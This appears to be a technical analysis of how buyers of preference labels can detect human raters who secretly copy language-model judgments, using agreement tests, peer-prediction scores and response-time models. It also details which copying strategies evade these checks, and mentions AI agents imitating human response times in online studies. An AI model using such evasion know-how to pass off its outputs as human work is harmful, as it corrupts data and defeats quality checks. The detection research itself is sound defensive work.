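Models agree with each other more than they agree with people, but the gap can be as small as the 7.5 percentage points in Cao and colleagues' data. If honest raters matched the auditor's model on 66.5% of pairs, and raters who copied some other model matched it on 74.0%, the auditor would need about 520 labels to reach a likelihood ratio of 1,000, compared with 60 in the earlier example. That number is probably too high for an auditor who chooses the reference models well, because the 21 models in the data ranged from tiny to enormous. The reference labels also mixed human preferences, AI preferences and benchmark answers.

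Like averaged labels, a majority vote hides individual differences, so agreement with a human majority overstates how often a model matches any one person. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, two people agreed on 56.0% of pairs, and the model agreed with the majority on 72.0%. If every pair divided people to the same degree, the model would match an individual on about 58% of pairs. The lower figure is the relevant one for an audit, which examines individual raters.

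Allowing ties also affects agreement rates. Casu and colleagues had six people judge the same 120 pairs, then excluded one who agreed less with the others. Among the remaining five, 63% of the disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice, so an agreement rate from a project that allowed ties is a poor baseline for one that didn't. The highest published figure for human agreement, a weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3, isn't comparable with the table either, because Wang and colleagues used a version of kappa that penalises small differences on the seven-point scale only lightly, and they filtered the labels to keep those that agreed most closely.

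The baseline also depends on who the honest raters are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model's scores for 1,600 summaries with scores from two groups of people. The correlation was 0.43–0.61 with three experts and 0.03–0.07 with five crowd workers. These were scores for single summaries, but the same problem could easily arise with pairs. If an auditor compared an honest expert with a baseline from crowd workers, the expert would look like a model user. The verified raters should have the same background and training as the people under audit and do the same kind of task.

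### Easy pairs and disputed pairs

When one reply is plainly wrong, honest raters and models both choose the other. If both do so 98% of the time, a match with the model judge has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even a thousand such matches are no evidence that a rater used a model. Including many easy pairs mostly raises every rater's agreement with the judge. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, the kappa between a model and the human majority was 0.78 for a comparison with a clear winner and 0.43 for a closer one.

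Disputed pairs are far more useful. Suppose that honest raters side with the model on 30% of them, while raters who copy a model side with it on 90%. Each label then multiplies the likelihood ratio by one of these numbers:

- a match: 0.90 / 0.30 = 3
- a mismatch: 0.10 / 0.70 ≈ 0.14

The average gain in the logarithm for a rater who copies every choice is

0.9 × 1.099 − 0.1 × 1.946 ≈ 0.794 per label

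Reaching a ratio of 1,000 therefore takes about nine labels (6.91 / 0.794), compared with about 60 on ordinary pairs. In practice, nine is a little too few, because a copying rater has just a 39% chance of matching all nine. Nine matches give a ratio of 19,683, but eight matches and a mismatch give only 937. With twelve labels, ten matches are enough, and about 89% of copying raters would match that often, compared with about one in 5,000 honest raters. The figure for honest raters holds only if each of them sides with the model on 30% of these pairs, and in practice some won't.

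Pairs on which most people prefer one response and most models prefer the other may be uncommon. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) gave 13 models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers the same instructions for classifying political texts. The models disagreed with people mostly on texts that also divided people. If preference labels follow the same pattern, a model that disagrees with the human majority will usually do so on pairs where people are split perhaps 60 to 40.

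Known differences in taste can help an auditor find pairs on which people and models are likely to disagree. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, people chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, compared with an average of 56.7% for the three models. On 37 of the 500 pairs, the models agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The models chose the more correct report in 68–78% of these cases, while people chose it in 40.5%. An auditor could search for such pairs or write some.

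If we count how often a rater chose the more correct report, we need just under 30 pairs of this kind to reach a ratio of 1,000, three times as many as in the invented example. The human figure comes from only 37 pairs, so it could be off by 16 points in either direction. But Sun and colleagues picked the pairs using the models' assessments and not the human votes, so the selection didn't exaggerate the gap.

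### The cost of verified labels and the effect of noise

To establish that a pair is disputed, the auditor needs several labels from people who certainly didn't use a model, such as people who worked under supervision. If the auditor selects pairs based on only a few such labels, the gap between people and models will look larger than it is.

Suppose that on 80% of pairs, each honest rater has an 80% chance of agreeing with the model, and that on the other 20%, the truly disputed pairs, the chance is 30%. Overall agreement is then 70%, as in the earlier example. Three verified raters label every pair, and the auditor keeps the pairs on which at least two of them disagree with the model. About 24% of pairs meet this criterion, so collecting 100 takes about 420 pairs and 1,250 labels. At a dollar or more per label, the labeling costs at least $1,250. The auditor can spread this cost by giving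 the same pairs to every rater in the pool.

About a third of the selected pairs aren't truly disputed. Most honest raters would side with the model on them, but two of the three verified raters happened not to. The auditor's estimate of honest agreement depends heavily on which labels go into it:

| Labels used to measure honest agreement on the selected pairs | Honest agreement with the model | Labels apparently needed for a ratio of 1,000 |
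|---|---|---|
| The same three labels used for selection | 23% | 7 |
| New labels from other verified raters | 47% | 17 |

The second row is correct. An auditor who relied on the first would treat each match as about twice as strong evidence as it is. To avoid this, the auditor can choose pairs with one set of labels and measure the baseline with another. One new label on each of the 100 selected pairs would give the honest rate to within about ten percentage points.

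The models' choices are noisy too. If the auditor selects pairs using a single run of the model, some will be pairs on which the model usually chooses differently, and a rater who copied the model would match that run less often than expected. In Cao and colleagues' data, selection lowered agreement between models from 74.0% on all pairs to 49.8% on pairs they selected because at least a third of the models dissented.

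Someone should also read the selected pairs, because when all the models oppose the human majority, the verified raters may have missed something. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, looked at a multiple-choice test that 37 models had taken and found seven questions on which at least 36 of them gave the same answer and the key marked it wrong. In six of the seven, the key itself was wrong or more than one answer was correct. If the verified raters have made a similar mistake on a pair, a careful, honest rater would side with the models and look as if they had used one.

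### When the rater's model is unknown

An auditor rarely knows which model a rater might have used, so they might compare the rater with ten models and report the closest match. This makes honest raters look suspicious. If an honest rater agreed with each of ten unrelated models at a long-run rate of 70%, the closest match over 60 pairs would average about 79% agreement.

A better method is to calculate a likelihood ratio for each model and average the ratios, giving more weight to the models that raters are more likely to use. With ten equally likely models, averaging reduces the ratio by at most a factor of ten, which about 20 more ordinary labels or three more disputed ones would offset. This works if the rater used one of the ten throughout. Otherwise, the test depends on how closely the rater's model resembles one of the ten.

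Models resemble each other, including in their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

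A pairwise comparison has only one wrong option, so two models that are both wrong always agree. What matters is whether they are wrong on the same pairs. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on 1,133 pairs with trusted labels. They used five open-weight models with two prompts each, making ten judges, and found a mean correlation between the judges' errors of 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

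n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

Here n is the number of judges and r is the mean error correlation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the same formula to nine models from seven families and found that they were equivalent to about two independent judges, both on language-inference questions and on pairwise preferences. Human annotators on the inference questions were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges.

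An auditor can use one model as a stand-in for another because models often make the same errors. Hossain and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, had a mean error correlation of 0.56. Each was right on about 92% of the pairs. By these figures, when one of the three disagrees with the trusted label, a second also disagrees about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

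Suppose a rater copies Claude and the auditor has only GPT. If honest raters side with GPT on 30% of disputed pairs and the copying rater does so on 60%, the auditor needs about 37 labels instead of nine to reach a likelihood ratio of 1,000. The same calculation gives about 18 labels on a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, where the three models disagreed with the labels more often and their errors were slightly more correlated. The auditor can probably do better by choosing disputed pairs on which models from several companies all make the same choice, since a model outside the list is then more likely to make it too.

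The substitution also seems to work between cheaper and more expensive models from the same company. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had models rate responses against written criteria. On HelpSteer2, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between models but only 0.31 between models and human labels. The companies' more expensive models repeated many of the cheaper models' errors. The models rated single responses, so the figures may not hold for pairs.

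A small open-weight model is a poor substitute for a frontier model in this comparison. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between open-weight and frontier models. On pairs where an open-weight model disagrees with the trusted label, a frontier model would side with the open-weight model only about 14% of the time. If honest raters side with it on 30% of those pairs, a rater who copies a frontier model will look less suspicious than an honest one. An auditor who uses a small model to save money could therefore miss raters who copy a frontier model.

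Substitution also works less well when the choice between responses is a matter of taste. The eight frontier models in *LLMAdBench* had low agreement on where to put an advertisement. Cao and colleagues found that models mostly agree on which of two responses is clearer or more detailed, but give these qualities different weights. The weights can differ even within a model family. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while the older Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. These differences may partly explain why J-Detector did so much worse on HelpSteer2 when Li and colleagues mixed several models.

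By contrast, two runs of the same model can make nearly the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94–0.97 between runs of the same Qwen3 model, though only 0.66–0.71 for a MiniMax model. Identifying the rater's model is therefore worth some effort. If several raters match one reference model much more closely than the others, the auditor can add that model's other versions and settings to the list, then test the raters again on new pairs.

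Detection can fail even when the auditor knows which model the raters used. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) took real preference labels and replaced some of the raters with simulated ones who either copied GPT-4, clicked at random, or nearly always gave the most common label. One of the scores they tried is closely related to the agreement test. It gives a rater credit for agreeing with other raters only when their shared choice differs from the auditor's GPT-4 label, so a rater who copies GPT-4 earns little credit. Its average AUC was 0.70, and in the worst tenth of the simulated pools it was 0.45 or lower, which is worse than guessing.

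The score performed poorly partly because it had to detect careless raters as well as copiers, and random clicks often differ from the model's choice. It did particularly badly when few raters copied the model. A more complex score that also conditions on GPT-4's answers reached 0.85 on the same data.

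## Scoring raters on what they add beyond a model's answers

The more complex score that reached 0.85 on GPT-4 copiers comes from a family of methods called peer prediction. These methods measure how much a rater's labels reveal about other raters' labels, without needing the right answers, whereas the plain agreement test measures how closely a rater's labels resemble a model's. Two people who read the same pair of responses carefully should give related labels. Someone who didn't read the responses should give labels unrelated to anyone else's, unless those labels came from a source that other raters also used.

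### Peer prediction and shared shortcuts

The simplest form, output agreement, gives a rater credit for every label that matches another randomly chosen rater's. This can reward laziness. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, 5% of a set of messages are toxic, and a rater who marks every message "not toxic" without reading it could score higher than one who reads them all.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) introduced correlated agreement, a scoring method that removes this advantage with a penalty. A rater gains a point when their label matches a peer's on the same pair, and loses a point when their label on one pair matches the peer's label on a different pair. A rater who always picks the first response matches the peer equally often in both cases, so the points cancel out. Shnayder and colleagues proved that no equilibrium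 gives raters a higher score than honest reporting, and that honest reporting scores strictly higher than skipping the work.

That proof assumes that raters have nothing in common except their careful judgment of the item. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, objected that students who grade each other's essays can instead coordinate on length, formatting and grammatical errors, which they can see at a glance. They proved that a scoring rule can't guarantee that honest work pays everyone best if it uses only the raters' reports and no knowledge of how the signals are distributed. Such a rule can't distinguish the signal the buyer wants from another shared signal that takes less effort to observe.

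A language model gives raters a much better shortcut than essay length does. Suppose that a model judge picks the first response on half the pairs, that two honest raters agree on 70% of pairs, and that each honest rater also agrees with the model on 70%. Agreement across different pairs is then 50%, so an honest rater's correlated-agreement score is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 with any peer. A rater who copies the model also scores 0.20 with an honest peer, but scores 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 with another copier. If one in five peers copies the model, a copier averages 0.26 and an honest rater still averages 0.20, so a buyer who removed the lowest scorers would remove honest raters first.

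Gao and colleagues recommend paying for agreement with a few trusted evaluators, such as teaching assistants, and paying a flat rate on all other items. They showed that this needs fewer trusted reports than combining it with peer prediction. It works against students who look only at essay length, but it would fail in this example, because a copier and an honest rater each match a verified human on 70% of pairs.

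### The conditioned score

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to give the scoring rule a sample of the shortcut itself. Their score, conditioned correlated agreement, works as follows:

1. Have a model judge each pair, and group the pairs by the model's answer.
2. For each pair the rater labelled, choose a random peer who also labelled it. Add a point if their labels match.
3. Choose another pair from the same group that this peer labelled. Subtract a point if the peer's label there matches the rater's label on the original pair.
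4. Average the points within each group, then combine the groups in proportion to their size.

The model gives the same answer for every pair in a group, so copying it produces as much agreement across different pairs as on the same pair. A rater can raise the score only with information that the model's answer lacks.

Take the pairs on which the model says A, and suppose that two honest raters label them like this:

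| | Peer says A | Peer says B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater says A | 55% | 15% |
| Rater says B | 15% | 15% |

They agree on 55% + 15% = 70% of these pairs. Each says A 70% of the time, so across different pairs they would agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. The honest rater's score is

0.70 − 0.58 = 0.12

A copier always chooses A in this group. An honest peer chooses A 70% of the time, so the copier agrees with the peer 70% of the time on the same pair and 70% of the time across different pairs, and scores 0.70 − 0.70 = 0. Two copiers score 1 − 1 = 0 with each other, which removes the advantage they had under ordinary correlated agreement. A random clicker also averages 0, as does an honest rater who always happens to match the model. A low score therefore means that a rater's labels add little to the model's, whatever the reason.

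Chance also affects the score. With 180 pairs and one random peer for each, a rater's score has a standard error of about 0.05. In this example, a copier would outscore an honest rater about 4% of the time. Averaging over more comparison pairs reduces the noise.

When labels have more than two options, two labels count as a match if they occur together on the same pair more often than they would if chosen independently. On a five-point scale, for example, "slightly better" and "much better" could match. The auditor can use the labels themselves to estimate which combinations match, although a large number of cheaters could distort the estimate.

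### The assumptions and which of them failed

Zhang and colleagues write Xᵢ and Xⱼ for the careful judgments of raters i and j, and Zᵢ and Zⱼ for the model answers the raters could submit instead. Z is the model answer that the auditor obtained, and Y is the true label. For a matter of preference, the true label is the considered human judgment that the buyer wants. Zhang and colleagues assume that honest judgments and model answers are related only through Y. This assumption would fail if people and models both favored long responses regardless of quality.

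Two further assumptions would protect the score against every form of cheating:

- Once the auditor's model answer is known, the rater's model answer reveals almost nothing more about the true label: Pr(Zᵢ, Y | Z) ≈ Pr(Zᵢ | Z) × Pr(Y | Z).
- Once the true label and the auditor's model answer are known, two raters' model answers are almost unrelated: Pr(Zᵢ, Zⱼ | Y, Z) ≈ Pr(Zᵢ | Y, Z) × Pr(Zⱼ | Y, Z).

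A less demanding assumption covers what Zhang and colleagues call naive strategies, in which a rater judges honestly with some fixed probability and otherwise copies a model or answers without regard to the responses. It requires honest raters to have more in common with each other, beyond the auditor's model answer, than copiers have with each other or with honest raters:

I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ | Z) > I(Zᵢ; Zⱼ | Z) and I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ | Z) > I(Zᵢ; Xⱼ | Z)

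Here I measures how far two sets of labels depart from independence within the groups:

I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ | Z) = Σ Pr(z) × Σ |Pr(xᵢ, xⱼ | z) − Pr(xᵢ | z) × Pr(xⱼ | z)|

The outer sum is over the model's possible answers, and the inner sum is over every combination of the two raters' labels. In the worked example, each of the four cells differs by 0.06 from its expected value under independence, so I is 0.24. This is twice the score of 0.12 because I includes the combinations that are less common than expected as well as those that are more common.

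To test the assumptions, Zhang and colleagues had five models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, and three small open-weight models from the Gemma, Phi and Mistral families) answer every question three times. The three runs served as Zᵢ, Zⱼ and Z. Both strong assumptions failed. Even when all three runs came from the same model, one run contained information about human labels, and about the other run, that the auditor's run did not account for.

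A likely reason is that a model changes its answer mostly on close pairs, where people are also more likely to choose the other response. Suppose that, of the pairs for which the auditor's run outputs A, 60% are clear and 40% are doubtful. Honest raters choose A 90% of the time on the clear pairs and 40% of the time on the doubtful ones, which produces exactly the percentages in the table above. Now suppose a copier reads neither response and submits the answers from a separate run, which differs from the auditor's on a quarter of the doubtful pairs. The copier's score against honest peers rises from 0 to 0.06, half of what an honest rater gets.

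The strong assumptions would be of limited use even if they nearly held. A cheater's maximum gain depends on the size of the errors in those assumptions and on the number of label options. On a five-point scale, errors of 0.001 allow a gain of up to 0.325 on the scale of I. Honest raters in the preference data had only 0.225 in common after conditioning on GPT-4, which is below that limit, so the guarantee would not apply to them.

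The less demanding assumption generally held when the auditor and the copiers used the same model. The one exception was copying from GPT-4 on preference labels, where two GPT-4 runs had 0.256 in common beyond the auditor's run, compared with 0.225 for two human raters. Zhang and colleagues mention this in a footnote, but this case is the most relevant to a buyer of preference labels.

### Partial use and blended judgments

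The same invented mixture of clear and doubtful pairs shows how raters with different habits would score. In each case, the peer is an honest rater.

| What the rater does | Score |
|---|---|
| Judges every pair | 0.12 |
| Submits the auditor's model answer on every pair | 0 |
| Submits that answer on a random half of pairs and judges the rest | 0.06 |
| Submits it on doubtful pairs and judges the clear ones | −0.02 |
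| Submits it on clear pairs and judges the doubtful ones | 0.14 |

Copying the model on a random half of the pairs is a naive strategy that lowers a rater's score in proportion to the copying. But real raters probably don't choose at random when to use a chatbot. A rater who copies only on difficult pairs scores even lower than one who copies on every pair, while a rater who copies only on easy pairs scores higher than an honest rater, because the model prevents occasional mistakes. Copying on easy pairs also harms the data least, so failing to detect it may not matter much to the buyer.

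The guarantee for naive strategies doesn't extend to a rater who forms a view, looks at the model's answer and combines the two. Zhang and colleagues prove this with an example. In one version, two honest raters agree on 90% of pairs and score 0.28. If both report A only when their own judgment and their model's answer are both A, they agree on every pair and score 0.32. The model's answers contain a pattern that the auditor's sample doesn't capture, and combining them with a rater's own judgment matches a peer's labels more closely than either rater's honest judgment does. An auditor looking for low scores would suspect these raters less than honest ones.

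Zhang and colleagues consider such strategies complex and impractical, closer to malice than to laziness. That is fair for a deliberate rule like the one in their proof, but blending one's own judgment with a model's is quite ordinary. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't make annotators faster, but annotators felt more confident in their work and adopted the suggestions often enough to shift the distribution of labels towards the model's. A rater who privately asks a chatbot for a second opinion could easily be swayed in the same way.

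Blending doesn't always raise the score. Suppose a rater reads every pair but switches to the model's answer half the time when they disagree. In the invented example, this rater scores 0.06, the same as someone who copies the model on a random half of the pairs without reading them. The two raters' labels are statistically identical, so no test based on the choices alone could tell them apart.

### The preference experiment

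Zhang and colleagues tested the score on 10,461 comparisons between answers from two language models. Four labellers recruited through Prolific, two ordinary and two expert, had rated each pair on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Each person labelled about 180 pairs on average, which implies roughly 230 labellers in total.

Nobody knew which of these people had cheated, if any, so Zhang and colleagues added their own cheaters. Some copied GPT-4, some clicked at random, and some gave the most common label on 90% of pairs. Each type made up at most 20% of the pool. The auditor's labels came from a separate run of GPT-4. For each share of GPT-4 copiers, the researchers averaged the results over 50 random mixtures of the other two types.

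They compared the conditioned score with four baselines. Output agreement and ordinary correlated agreement use only the raters' labels. Conditioned agreement, the simpler score described above, ignores matches between raters when the model gave the same label. The fourth, Dawid-Skene estimation, dates from 1979 and is still a standard way to combine labels from people of unknown reliability.

Dawid-Skene estimation treats the true labels as unknown and gives each rater a confusion matrix, which records how often the rater reports each label for each true label. The algorithm starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority choice. It then alternates between estimating each rater's error rates from the current estimate of the true labels and using those rates to revise the probabilities of the true labels, until the results settle. A rater's final score is the estimated chance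 that they report the true label.

The revision can overrule a majority. Suppose that one rater is right 90% of the time and says A, while two others are right 60% of the time and say B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4

so A has an 80% chance of being the true label. The multiplication is valid only if the raters make their errors independently. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), which tests groups of language models on accounting rules, cites a proof that correlated errors like those of language models can reverse the best estimate of the true label. Raters who copy one model violate the assumption completely. If three of the five raters on every pair copied the same model, the algorithm would take the model's answers for the truth, rate the copiers as perfect and give honest raters a score of about 70%. Copiers don't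 need to be a majority for this to begin, since many honest raters side with the model anyway.

The table gives the average AUC on the preference data for each model the simulated cheaters copied. The auditor always had a separate run of the same model.

| Model copied | Output agreement | Correlated agreement | Conditioned agreement | Dawid-Skene | Conditioned correlated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
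| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The conditioned score was clearly the best at detecting GPT-4 copiers. Even at the bottom tenth of the simulated mixtures, its AUC was 0.77, while all four baselines fell to between 0.40 and 0.45.

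With the four weaker models, Dawid-Skene estimation did as well or better, and it needs no model labels. These models probably disagreed with people so often that anyone who copied them stood out as a poor rater. But GPT-4's labels initially had more in common with human labels than two experts' labels had with each other, so the standard methods tend to wrongly score someone who copies GPT-4 as an excellent rater. Raters in late 2026 have access to far better models than GPT-4, so the GPT-4 row is the better guide to a current audit.

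The conditioned score worked on GPT-4 copiers even though its less demanding assumption had failed for them, probably because copiers made up at most a fifth of the pool. Most of a copier's peers were honest, and copiers had less in common with honest raters than honest raters had with each other. The failure would matter if copiers were often scored against other copiers. The published figures suggest that GPT-4 copiers might start to outscore honest raters once somewhat under half the pool copied. That much copying is plausible, since Velutharambath and colleagues cite a finding that 34% of Prolific participants reported using language models for open-ended questions, though using one for preference labels would save them less typing.

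Some of the original raters scored below the average cheater. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these raters may also have cheated, or may have received many pairs that were hard to judge. If some did cheat, the true AUC could be higher than 0.85, because they were counted as honest in the experiment. If they received hard pairs, a buyer who used the score would penalise them for the pairs they were assigned. An auditor can reduce that problem by assigning pairs at random, but specialist projects often can't do this.

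The AUC of 0.85 also covers all three kinds of cheater together, so it doesn't show how well the score ranks GPT-4 copiers alone against honest raters. Every simulated copier submitted the model's answer on every pair, so the experiment didn't directly test partial use.

### Choosing which model to condition on

The score works best when the auditor conditions on the same model the raters used. When the two models differed, the copiers' labels often retained much more information about human labels than random answers would, so copiers got credit for a chatbot's judgment.

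If the model is unknown, Zhang and colleagues propose computing the score for each candidate model and keeping the lowest. An honest rater should score reasonably well whichever model the auditor conditions on, while a copier should score badly on at least one. This was again the most robust method in a test where cheaters chose at random between two models and the auditor had labels from both. But keeping the lowest score, like reporting the closest match, makes honest raters look worse, so an auditor who adds candidate models needs to recalculate what counts as a normal score. Not knowing the model is less of a problem if every copier uses a different one, since their labels then have less in common and ordinary methods can detect them.

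The auditor doesn't have to run the model on every pair. In nearly every test, model labels for half the questions were enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement, and labels for a fifth were sometimes enough. But cost is rarely a reason to label fewer. Lambert puts the price of a frontier model's label at under a cent, so judging all 10,461 pairs once would cost about $100 at most.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version for written text, which might suit projects that collect reasons with their labels. They had GPT-4 turn each conference peer review into 19 scores, one for each aspect of the paper a reviewer might praise or criticise. They then removed what each review shared with a model's review of the same paper and compared the rest with other people's reviews. Because this method compares judgments and ignores wording, in principle it wouldn't penalise a reviewer who used a model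 only to polish their English. It beat a direct comparison of the scores, but the 19 aspects were chosen heuristically and the method has no theoretical guarantee. A reason of 10 to 50 words given with a label would also mention far fewer aspects than a peer review.

### The score with stronger models

*Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (NeurIPS 2025) tested the score with five models, all from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a test with current models since. The closest recent work, *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), applies peer prediction to the models themselves. It scores a model's answer by how much it helps a second model predict a third model's answer.

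The published figures give some reason to expect a weaker signal. After conditioning on one of the three small models, two human raters still shared about 0.28 on the scale of I. This fell to 0.27 with GPT-3.5 and 0.23 with GPT-4. Honest raters can earn less credit when the model predicts human choices better.

The score can be useful even when models and people agree closely. In the worked example, an honest rater agrees with the model exactly as often as with another honest rater, and still scores 0.12. But the score works only if people disagree with the model on the same pairs. If each honest rater had the same 70% chance of siding with the model on every pair, honest raters would score 0 and look the same as copiers.

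Nakamura and colleagues found a pattern close to that in their study of political texts. The models agreed with trained human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, on both reliable and unreliable tasks, while crowd workers agreed with the coders less. The models also differed from human labels mostly on texts that people disagreed about, where there is little shared human judgment to detect. Preference labels may be different, because people seem to share some tastes that models lack, such as the liking for figures in data reports that Sun and colleagues observed. Before relying on the score, a buyer can check this by computing it for verified raters. If they score close to 0, the score can't help with that task.

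Zhang and colleagues expect a different problem if models become much better judges than people. The score would then reward whatever people share beyond the model's answer, which could be a mistake. Suppose a fluent response contains a subtle error that the model catches and most people miss. Two honest raters who miss it gain credit for agreeing with each other and not with the model, while a more careful rater who spots it gains none. On technical pairs, where models may already be the better judges, the most competent raters could therefore receive low scores.

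## Testing response times

Agreement tests and peer prediction use only a rater's choices. Labelling software can also record how long each choice took, at almost no cost to the buyer. Checkers already look for unusually fast work, but an auditor can test three different things with response times:

- **Reading time:** whether the rater spent long enough on a pair to read both responses.
- **Regularity:** whether the rater's times vary as much as a person's normally do.
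- **Difficulty:** whether the rater slows down when the two responses are close in quality.

### Reading time

Adults read English prose at roughly 240 words a minute, so reading two 300-word responses takes about two and a half minutes. A rater who chooses after 15 seconds can't have read both. They may have copied a model's choice, clicked at random or skimmed, and the response time alone doesn't show which.

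The test can also miss raters who copy a chatbot's verdict. Pasting in a pair, waiting for the verdict and clicking might take 40 seconds however long the responses are. That is too little time to read 600 words but more than enough to read 100, so the test works best on long pairs, which honest raters are also most tempted to skim.

A minimum response time is easy to set badly. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), researchers looked for AI-written answers by inspecting participants who produced more than 4.3 characters a second, including the time they spent reading the question. Some of the answers had the structured, multi-paragraph reasoning typical of a chatbot, but many came from people who had written something short and fast. The cutoff was close to the average human typing speed, which many honest people exceed. The researchers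 could read the answers to separate the two groups, which is impossible with a preference label alone.

A safer minimum response time would be based on the fastest verified raters' times on pairs of similar length. An eye tracker would show whether someone had read both responses. In *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used one to record how long 30 people looked at each feature of a mobile phone contract, but that was in a laboratory, and most raters work at home.

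### Regularity

A rater who follows the same copying routine on every pair might have more even response times than an honest rater, whose times usually vary. Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, timed 1,854 people as they chose which of two invented social media posts was more likely to break a hate speech policy. The times had a long tail of slow decisions, even after adjusting for each person's speed.

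Copying a model's choices doesn't guarantee uniform response times, though. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and the length varies. On the same pairs of posts, Grok 4 averaged 1,600 tokens of reasoning, with a standard deviation of 1,822. At 100 tokens a second, someone copying its choices would wait 16 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 18 seconds.

Psychologists have recently argued over whether odd response times can reveal bots that complete whole experiments unaided. *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues, 2026) suggested that bots might already have entered one of the team's Prolific datasets, based on the distribution of response times and their autocorrelation (how well one time predicts the next). Chetverikov (2026) replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for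 now* that unusual times don't imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026), the original team accepted that these markers were insufficient, though they still think such studies are at risk.

A person who copies a model's choices should be harder to detect from response times than a bot, because the person still gets distracted, loses their place and takes breaks.

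### The drift-diffusion model

The difficulty test rests on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account in psychology of how people choose between two options. It treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts at zero and drifts up or down as the person thinks. When it reaches an upper boundary the person chooses response A, and when it reaches a lower boundary they choose B. At time t, the total is

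W(t) = v × t + noise

Here v is the drift, the average rate at which evidence favours A. It is large when A is clearly better and zero when the responses are equally good. The noise is a continuous random walk. The boundaries are at +c and −c, so a larger c describes a more cautious person, who wants more evidence before choosing. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the probability of choosing A as

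P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2cv))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score gap of 2cv, so the drift-diffusion model predicts the same choice probabilities and also predicts response times.

That prediction takes only a short argument. The total finishes at +c with probability P and at −c with probability 1 − P, so on average it finishes at c × (2P − 1). It moves by v per second on average, which gives

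mean decision time = c × (2P − 1) / v

As v approaches zero, the mean time rises towards its maximum, c². Close pairs take longest.

| Score gap | Chance of choosing the better response | Mean decision time relative to an even pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% |
| 4 | 98% | 48% |

The effect is modest unless one response is much better, and reading time makes it a smaller fraction of the total. If reading takes 60 seconds and deciding on an even pair takes another 20, a pair with a score gap of 2 takes 75 seconds instead of 80. Individual decision times also vary widely, with a standard deviation on an even pair of 82% of the mean in this model.

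### From the model to a difficulty test

An honest rater should slow down on close pairs. A copier who doesn't read the responses has no reason to, so their times should depend on how long the text takes to copy and how long the model takes to answer. An auditor could look for the difference by fitting this equation to each rater's times:

log(time) = s + r × log(words) + d × closeness + noise

The constant s reflects the rater's general speed, r measures how much longer they take on longer pairs, and d measures how much they slow down on close ones. We should expect d to be positive for an honest rater and near zero for a copier or a random clicker. The auditor can measure closeness by how evenly verified raters split on the pair. The rater's own statement that a preference was slight is not a reliable measure, since a model may have supplied it.

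Easy pairs, which are nearly useless in an agreement test, are useful here because an honest rater should be quick on them.

Nobody appears to have used response times to test for model use in preference labels. The method is inferred from research on how people decide, and its error rates are unknown.

The closest experiment is reported in a conference abstract about autonomous agents, *Of Bots and Men*, by Link, Özüdoğru and colleagues. They had an AI agent complete a reading task in which participants build a sentence by repeatedly choosing between two words. The agent's average times and accuracy were close to people's, but it slowed down too much at the ends of sentences and didn't slow down at a point where the theory predicts that people will.

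A classifier trained only on human data caught every agent, but about two thirds of the participants it flagged were human. Adding a second classifier, trained on both human and agent data, removed all the errors. An auditor of preference labels could collect similar training data by paying some verified raters to copy a model's choices. Predicting human response times would be harder. Researchers can predict precisely which words slow readers down, but they have no comparable predictions for pairs of chatbot responses.

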